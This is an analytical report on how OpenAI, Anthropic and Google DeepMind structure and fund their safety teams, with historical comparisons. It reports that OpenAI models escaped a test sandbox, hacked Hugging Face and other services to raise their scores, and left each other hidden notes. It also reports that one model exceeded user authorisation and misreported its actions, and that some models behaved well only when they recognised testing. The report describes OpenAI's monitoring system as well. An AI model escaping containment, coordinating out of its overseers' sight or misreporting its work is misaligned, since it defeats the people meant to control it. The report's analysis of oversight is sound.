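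This was the second change in the reporting line within the year. Sam Altman had already stopped overseeing safety and security directly to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. Safety went to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which cites The Information.

### Chen's reasons and Brockman's defence

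Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. In a statement reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

His argument is most convincing for faults that arise in training, which a team brought in shortly before launch can't easily undo. The interview studies also support him, since product teams were most receptive to ethics staff at the design stage. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics think a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay a product, than one that reports separately.

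Brockman defended OpenAI's record in a Bloomberg podcast in September. According to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), he said that OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about the risks of AI and still had a culture of facing uncomfortable questions. He pointed out that it had slowed several training runs and gone through a very painful reset of its processes. He was defending the company's culture more than the new reporting line, and the slowdown he cited came after a serious security incident.

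### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Unlike Superalignment, the team dealt with models that OpenAI was about to release. Its tests supported the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so the team is an example of a mixed arrangement.

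The Preparedness team often changed leaders. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. After Candela's exit, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the committee at the time.

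In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparedness team. Altman said they would make changes across the whole company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The report, summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, linked the change to preparations for a stock market listing and to Altman's request that staff drop "side quests".

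OpenAI answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different senior people now handle different risks and, in effect, that the work continues. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself, one of the three areas in the company's statement. They disagree about whether these people and their staff still make up a team. The two accounts could both be accurate if the Financial Times meant a unit with its own head and OpenAI meant everyone who does this kind of work. OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025 while keeping the name.

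The name matters less for continuity than whether someone still reviews all the results together. If a model could break into a laboratory's computers and interpret the biological data it found there, the cybersecurity lead and the biology lead might each see a moderate risk. By OpenAI's account, Jain could combine the two assessments, but Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

The change probably had less effect on who could approve releases, since the company's leaders already had the final say over the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does firmly require safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026.

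### From the Hugging Face incident to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July, soon after the merger, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment isolated from outside systems. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, they got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face for data that would help them score higher. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also attacked four other services. For months beforehand, the AI agents had left each other notes on a message board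 that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

Over the next ten weeks OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its strongest models several times.

| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same incident and early test results for Astra |
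| Parts of the development and release of Astra | Released 3 September | Signs of Critical hacking ability |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from late September | A model in training reached the internet |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI made the August pauses in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to give itself time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of what its models did, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had previously concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

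Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

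OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce their outputs (inference compute). This differs from the 20% of its total compute that OpenAI promised for alignment in 2023. If the monitored work used 30 of the company's 100 units of compute, monitoring would take about 6 more. The amount rises automatically when OpenAI runs more models, so nobody has to argue for it each quarter. OpenAI could still reduce it by monitoring less or choosing detectors that need less compute.

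Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by September it was confident the model had. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra six days later. Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

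On 20 September, a model in training used an error in the network's settings to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. The company later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

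On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The new model gave up on hard tasks less often than its predecessor but did worse on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

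### Did the merger give safety staff a hold on training?

Chen had promised safety staff an earlier role, and within about six weeks of the merger they were among the people expected to stop a suspicious training run. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In August, Glaese helped present the new requirements to reporters (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*). By November, every model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

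These powers are much stronger than any Superalignment is known to have had, and they are expensive to use. OpenAI held back its largest run and cancelled a model a day before its annual developer conference, when a company that only wanted to look careful could have published a new policy and carried on training. People who run training can make such changes quickly, whereas a separate team would have had to persuade them first.

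The order of events supports the view that the incident forced the pauses. OpenAI merged the teams in July but announced no pause until after it had disclosed the break-in. Brockman connected the two in a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. He wrote that the incident had exposed the company's mistake and that OpenAI was strengthening its requirements "accordingly". OpenAI was also under political pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that House Democrats had demanded answers about rogue agents and that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate.

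David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear and "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* and People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

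OpenAI says the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the Astra delay partly supports this. Astra's test results would have required stronger safeguards even if no model had escaped. But that requirement came from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote long before the merger, so the credit belongs to a written rule and to the people who tested Astra against it. If the Financial Times is right about the Preparedness team, the rule has outlasted the team that worked on it.

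Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. In August Anthropic was releasing models to selected partners first, but it saw no need to pause training as OpenAI had, because it thought its existing safeguards prevented the behaviour that would require a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The merger may explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not, but so may the seriousness of OpenAI's incident. In February Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), while OpenAI still had one for models at the Critical level.

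The break-in explains the August pauses better than the merger does. It revealed a specific gap in monitoring, and much of the work during the pause went into closing it. The merger may have helped OpenAI act faster, but there is little reason to think the company would have stopped training that month without the break-in.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for integration, because OpenAI found the problems in its own tests, and no outsider had been harmed by that model or knew about its faults. But OpenAI was under some outside pressure when it made the decision, eight days after another model had reached the internet and in a month when Altman and other industry leaders had publicly called for slower development. Customers would also have noticed the faults. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product, so fixing it had a high *p* in the funding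 rule's terms. The case therefore doesn't show whether safety staff could stop a model that customers would have liked.

### What would settle the question?

Internal records would be the most useful evidence for separating the effect of integration from that of the break-in. If safety staff had proposed wider monitoring or a pause before the break-in and managers had agreed, integration would explain much of the change. If managers had refused and then changed their minds in late July, the break-in would be the better explanation. Records from before the merger also matter, because Kolter had already testified that the board's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay. Safety staff may have had more influence under the old structure than its critics or Chen assumed.

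OpenAI has publicised the occasions on which it slowed down, but outsiders don't know how often safety staff asked for a delay and were refused, which would be just as informative. Three pauses would suggest that safety staff had real authority if they had asked for three, but if they had asked for thirty, it would suggest that managers agreed only when they had little choice.

A quiet period would also test whether the new powers can last without a crisis to support them. If a year passes without a public incident and a rival takes the lead, OpenAI will have strong reasons to monitor less and shorten its reviews. The post on equilibrium analysis described earlier predicts that safety effort falls as visible failures become rarer. The powers will have lasted if monitoring still covers every run with tools and safety staff still occasionally stop one.

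Some outside evidence will come from agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations, which study or test AI models, will examine OpenAI's work from inside. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

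Apollo will check whether training encourages models to work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them if they did. These checks should show how well the safeguards work, but may reveal much less about who can insist on them, partly because Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently.

### One executive for both speed and safety

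Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, as is Chen, one level above. Brockman said in the Bloomberg podcast that either Chen or the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, decides which research projects get computing power. The same executive can therefore be responsible for delivering the next model, judging its risks and allocating computing power to the people who look for those risks.

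An advantage of combining these jobs is that one executive can weigh the risk of an accident against the cost of delay. Suppose a training run behaves suspiciously. Stopping it for a week would cost the company 3 units, while continuing carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost 100. The expected loss from continuing is 5, so the company should stop. If the risk were only 1%, the expected loss would be 1 and the company should continue, but a safety lead with no responsibility for the schedule might still stop the run.

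The comparison goes wrong if the executive is more likely to be blamed for a delay than for an accident. Everyone notices a late model, but an accident may never become public. If the executive expects to be blamed for only half of all accidents, the expected personal loss from continuing falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from stopping, so the executive continues the run. After a widely reported incident, the executive may expect any further accident to become public. The expected loss then returns to 5, and the executive stops the run. This could explain why an integrated organisation is cautious after a public failure and less cautious a year later, with the same people in the same jobs.

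A second channel outside research would reduce the danger. The security team comes closest to providing one, because its staff also receive the monitoring alerts and reported to Brockman after the change earlier in the year. But in July Brockman also took over the ChatGPT product business, so he too has a conflict of interest, between security and sales.

The Safety Advisory Group could be another channel. Its members come from across the company, but OpenAI did not name them in its 2025 framework, so outsiders could not tell how many worked for the executives whose plans they reviewed. Agarwal, its chair that year, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Kolter's board committee is more clearly independent of the research organisation, but it depends on the company to bring it the difficult cases. In November OpenAI wrote that its risk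 decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not specify which decisions must go to either body.

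## Have separate safety research groups lasted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sustained long-range safety research much longer than OpenAI kept its Superalignment or Mission Alignment teams. However, researchers at both companies now do more work on current models, so the groups that have lasted are closer to the mixed arrangement than to the standalone one.

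### Anthropic's research groups

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They say they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In a 2023 statement, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic named six teams that studied AI risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. A former UK government official was also launching a red-teaming group.

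Anthropic's *Research* page still listed three of the six teams and the red team in December 2026. Assurance was missing, but the company may have renamed it or merged it with another team. Security and Trust & Safety were also missing, probably because the page covers only research.

| Group | In place by | Main work | Link to the models Anthropic sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2023 | Understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones honest and harmless | Develops training methods for Claude, shapes its character and tests its behaviour |
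| Interpretability | 2021 | Explaining the computations inside models | Contributes to checks before release |
| Societal Impacts | 2023 | Studying how people use AI and how it affects them | Works closely with the policy team and with Safeguards, which tries to prevent misuse |
| Frontier Red Team | About 2023 | Testing for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking and biology | Gives evidence of new risks to policymakers and industry |

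The alignment team is the least separate of the four. Anthropic's *Alignment* page gives the team the job of creating the "ideal persona" for Claude, which is product work. The red team, by contrast, mainly addresses people outside the company. The *Frontier Red Team* page states that its mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of new risks and building early versions of defences.

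Anthropic does not publish a full organisation chart, but several of its safety groups have been run by senior leaders. Jan Leike has managed alignment researchers there since leaving OpenAI, where he co-led Superalignment, and Andrea Vallone joined in 2026 to work under him, The Decoder reported. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that he leads much of the company's safety work. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team, Societal Impacts and its economists into a new Anthropic Institute under another co-founder, Jack Clark.

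Staff numbers for the groups are not public, but Anthropic has disclosed what share of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was about 6% overall and 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

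The 6% is a share of research compute, and Anthropic also uses a great deal of compute to serve customers. If research took 60% of all compute, safety would get 3.6%. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains. The figure covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic intends to publish such numbers regularly, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it proposes compute allocation as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. Several years of figures would show whether the safety share falls when a rival takes the lead.

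### How interpretability became part of release checks

Anthropic has studied interpretability since its first year. The early work used very small models because nobody knew how to read large ones. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so each number usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret.

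In October 2023 Anthropic researchers published a way to separate these concepts in a small model. They trained a second program to rewrite each internal state, *x*, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at that moment. The program learns the dictionary by minimising

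‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. The result is a short description of each state, and researchers can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

In May 2024 the team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were already using. They found millions of features, including some related to deception and to security flaws in code. They could also change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a feature, which was good evidence that the features helped produce it.

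In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether such tools could help find a hidden fault in a model. The three teams that discovered the model's concealed goal could examine its internals and training data. The team that failed could only send it messages, as a customer would. The successful teams also used other methods, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

Anthropic first used interpretability in a pre-release safety assessment for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. They compared its internal activity at different stages of training and found that features connected with fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger. When they suppressed signals of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary testing would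 have had trouble revealing this because it records only what the model does.

According to Anthropic, the team mapped the mechanisms inside models in its early work and now increasingly studies why real models behave as they do. One newer method trains Claude to translate its internal states into readable text, which could make dishonest reasoning easier to spot.

Interpretability had no use in release checks for its first four years, so that use can't explain why it survived them. During that time the research depended mostly on leaders who thought it important, or in terms of the funding rule, on *v*. It now has a practical use as well. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic acknowledged in its stock market prospectus that a model's awareness of being evaluated significantly limits the company's ability to judge the model's safety.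 That gives Anthropic a good reason to keep people who can study a model's internals.

This probably makes the team's position more secure, but its original research may suffer, because a researcher who has to examine a new model every few months has less time for the basic theory of how models work. The checks also have limits. After Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing, which used many methods besides interpretability, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added a test based on a faulty hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. Leaders could respond to such a failure by spending more on interpretability or by relying on simpler tests, and no published budget shows which they chose.

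### Google DeepMind's long-range researchers and the Gemini safety team

Google DeepMind's main group for severe long-term risks is called AGI Safety and Alignment. In August 2024, its leaders said in a public post that it had two parts. One worked on alignment, including interpretability and ways to supervise AI systems that people can no longer check unaided. The other, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous abilities and worked on the company's safety framework. The leaders gave no headcount but said the group had grown 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024, making it about 1.9 times as large in under two years.

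Anca Dragan's organisation included both AGI Safety and Alignment, which did long-range research, and Gemini Safety, which trained Google's current models to behave safely. Having one executive responsible for both makes it easier for the long-range researchers to get access to new models and to have their methods used. The executive can also move people from long-range work to Gemini when a launch is close, without asking another division.

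Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lasted, but its research questions have changed in a similar way to Anthropic's. In March 2025 the team reported that the dictionary method, one of its main research programmes, was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique called a probe, and it cut back its work on the method. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. By early 2026 Google was using probes to detect misuse of Gemini. The researchers gave scientific reasons for the change, and there is no sign that a product manager ordered it.

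In the company's August 2026 reorganisation, research on systems that do not yet exist stayed close to the model builders, while the responsibility team, which dealt partly with chatbots' effects on current users, moved to global affairs. Working on present-day harms did not prevent that team's move, perhaps because such work is less useful to the people training the next model.

Google DeepMind has one less source of pressure than Anthropic, because it does not have to persuade outside investors to pay for its research. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and could easily afford a safety group many times larger. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

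But being able to afford a team does not give Alphabet a reason to keep it. Alphabet was profitable when it cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and Google was profitable when its Ethical AI team lost both leaders. Safety experiments at Google DeepMind also use chips that Google might otherwise rent to customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic alone plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

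Alphabet's size also makes safety spending harder to track. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how companies use AI chips, says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that it is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's ordinary business rather than frontier AI. Without that number, outsiders could not calculate the safety group's share of frontier research compute, even if they knew how much compute the group used.

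### Why have these groups survived?

The founders' values are the most obvious explanation for why separate safety groups have lasted at Anthropic. All seven co-founders were still at the company in April 2026, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). When a Vox reporter visited in July 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude 2, co-founder Jared Kaplan was leading an alignment meeting about deliberately training a version of Claude to deceive. The project had no obvious commercial use. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its senior protector when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work, but nothing comparable has happened at Anthropic.

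The founders also have the votes to keep control after the company's stock market listing. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, one special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on normal matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Shareholders who wanted to close the interpretability team would therefore have to convince the founders. This protection depends on the founders' judgement, since nobody else could easily make them keep a team they no longer wanted.

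Founder control can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind's founders sold their company in 2014 and its long-range group lasted anyway. But the co-founders kept senior positions for years, so their values may still have mattered. Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in 2026. If the group keeps its staff and research questions for several years under his successor, that will strengthen the case that it doesn't depend on one person's support.

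Reputation may also help safety teams last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he has long wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. If so, Anthropic would lose some of the researchers it needs to build better models if it closed a well-known safety team.

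That evidence comes from the person with the most to gain from the claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to name practices its leaders value, which could make those practices seem more important than they are. Concern for its reputation also gives Anthropic a reason to keep the parts of a team that outsiders can see, such as its name, website and papers, but a much weaker reason to keep the team's share of compute.

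Usefulness to products explains well why Gemini Safety and the alignment team, which helps train Claude, have survived. It is a less convincing explanation for Societal Impacts. The team's findings about how AI affects people may help Anthropic's policy staff, but some could also be awkward for sales.

Anthropic has meanwhile grown fast enough to avoid closing a safety team to pay for a product team, the kind of choice that ended several other teams. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, and its staff grew from roughly 2,300 at the end of that year to about 5,300 by September 2026. By mid-2026 it also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Growth alone does not protect a safety team, however, since OpenAI was hiring quickly when it closed Superalignment. Growth can also hide a relative decline. A safety group that stayed at 100 people during those nine months would have fallen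 from 4.3% of Anthropic's staff to 1.9%.

The founders' support probably mattered most while the research had little practical use, and revenue growth made that support easy to give. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between safety research and survival. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If sales fell, it would have to find savings elsewhere, although it might have idle chips that safety researchers could use.

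### From a fixed rule to the leaders' judgement

Anthropic's safety staff have at times delayed a product. In February 2025 they warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

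Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, supported the safety staff by requiring stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of capability. If the company could not put those safeguards in place at once, it had to take a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its earlier commitment to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic now relies more on disclosure instead. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report explaining its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports, and outside experts may review them, according to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments. The company also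 publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

The change makes a safety team's job harder in a dispute, so the team can lose some authority even if it otherwise stays the same. Suppose a new model reaches a dangerous level of capability and its safeguards need two more months. Under a fixed rule, the team has to show that the model has reached that level and the safeguards are not ready. When leaders decide case by case, the team also has to show that waiting is justified, and leaders can answer that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Disclosure helps the team if leaders would be embarrassed to publish their reasons.

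Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without such a rule. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

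Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, which gives safety researchers a short head start with each model. Few other safety teams are known to have had a similar advantage.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking these measures at face value. No outsider saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work, which is hard to do because the alignment team's training makes Claude more useful as well as safer. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before Amodei presented it as an example to the industry, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The article still argues that Anthropic moved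 something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The delay is also small compared with how much faster the company now works. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

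### Departures and security failures

Two departures from Anthropic drew attention in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, left in February and wrote in a farewell post that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over concerns that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Coxon wrote that those developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

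Neither departure is known to have closed a team, and Anthropic was also recruiting safety researchers from OpenAI. Two people are very few in a company of thousands, but their reasons matter more. Both criticised the direction of the company or the industry. Unlike Leike at OpenAI, neither complained publicly of a shortage of chips.

Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic works hard to maintain a safety culture, with visible results, especially among technical staff, but that much of the company does not share it. Rapid hiring may be one reason, since at least 3,000 of the 5,300 people employed in September 2026, or 57%, had joined since the start of the year. Many of them had never worked at Anthropic when it was small enough for a co-founder to sit in on an alignment project.

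The security failures of summer 2026 affected resources more directly. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems without permission during hacking tests. An outside supplier had set up the test environment incorrectly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Competitive pressure usually moves people toward product work. But security work protects Anthropic's own systems and business, so the move is weak evidence of support for long-range research.

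### Does the safety work serve Anthropic's image?

Some critics think Anthropic's safety work is mainly a way to gain commercial or political advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerates dangers to get rules that favor it. A Fudan University analysis describes a broader strategy in which Anthropic's limits on military use, its cybersecurity work and its policy advocacy all strengthen its market position.

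Reed Albergotti, who reported Sacks's accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. The commentator Liron Shapira, another critic he quotes, also thinks they are sincere, but objects that a company which presents the safety problem as solvable and keeps building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. On this view, sincere and well-funded safety teams could make the overall danger worse.

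Mowshowitz's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. The prospectus does devote about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, but companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong.

Anthropic would have reason to fund visible safety teams whether it was sincere or self-interested, so decisions that put it at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. It kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. Anthropic gained some goodwill by letting selected organisations use the model to strengthen their defences, but a four-month delay was a lot to give up for publicity. Publishing the 6% figure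 also did little for its image, since many readers would have expected more from a company known for safety.

A company concerned about its image would first cut back on safety support where outsiders can't see it, for example by rejecting more of a safety team's requests for chips or for a delay. Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei has promised them access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz thinks they have had less access than that so far, partly because full access would expose trade secrets.

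## What do corporate laboratories and NASA show about funding and independence?

DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so nobody knows whether their safety teams would survive thirty years of changing leaders or a long fall in revenue. Some older organisations have been through both. Large industrial laboratories spent decades on research with no immediate use, and economists have data on thousands of companies that did research. This evidence is the more useful for judging whether a company will wait for results. NASA, the US space agency, reorganised its safety staff after each of three fatal accidents, and public investigations recorded who paid those staff and who could overrule them. Its history is the better guide to whether people can criticise a programme that pays their wages.

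### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system until 1984. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, lists AT&T, DuPont, IBM and Xerox among the owners of the great corporate laboratories. Laboratories like these produced the transistor, the laser and the first computer with a graphical interface.

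AT&T's local telephone companies paid their parent a small percentage of their revenue each year, and part of this fee supported basic research. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, paid separately to develop particular equipment. Regulators set telephone prices to cover the system's costs plus a permitted profit, so callers paid for the research through their bills, whether or not it led to better telephones. AT&T also had few rivals that could win its customers by spending less on research.

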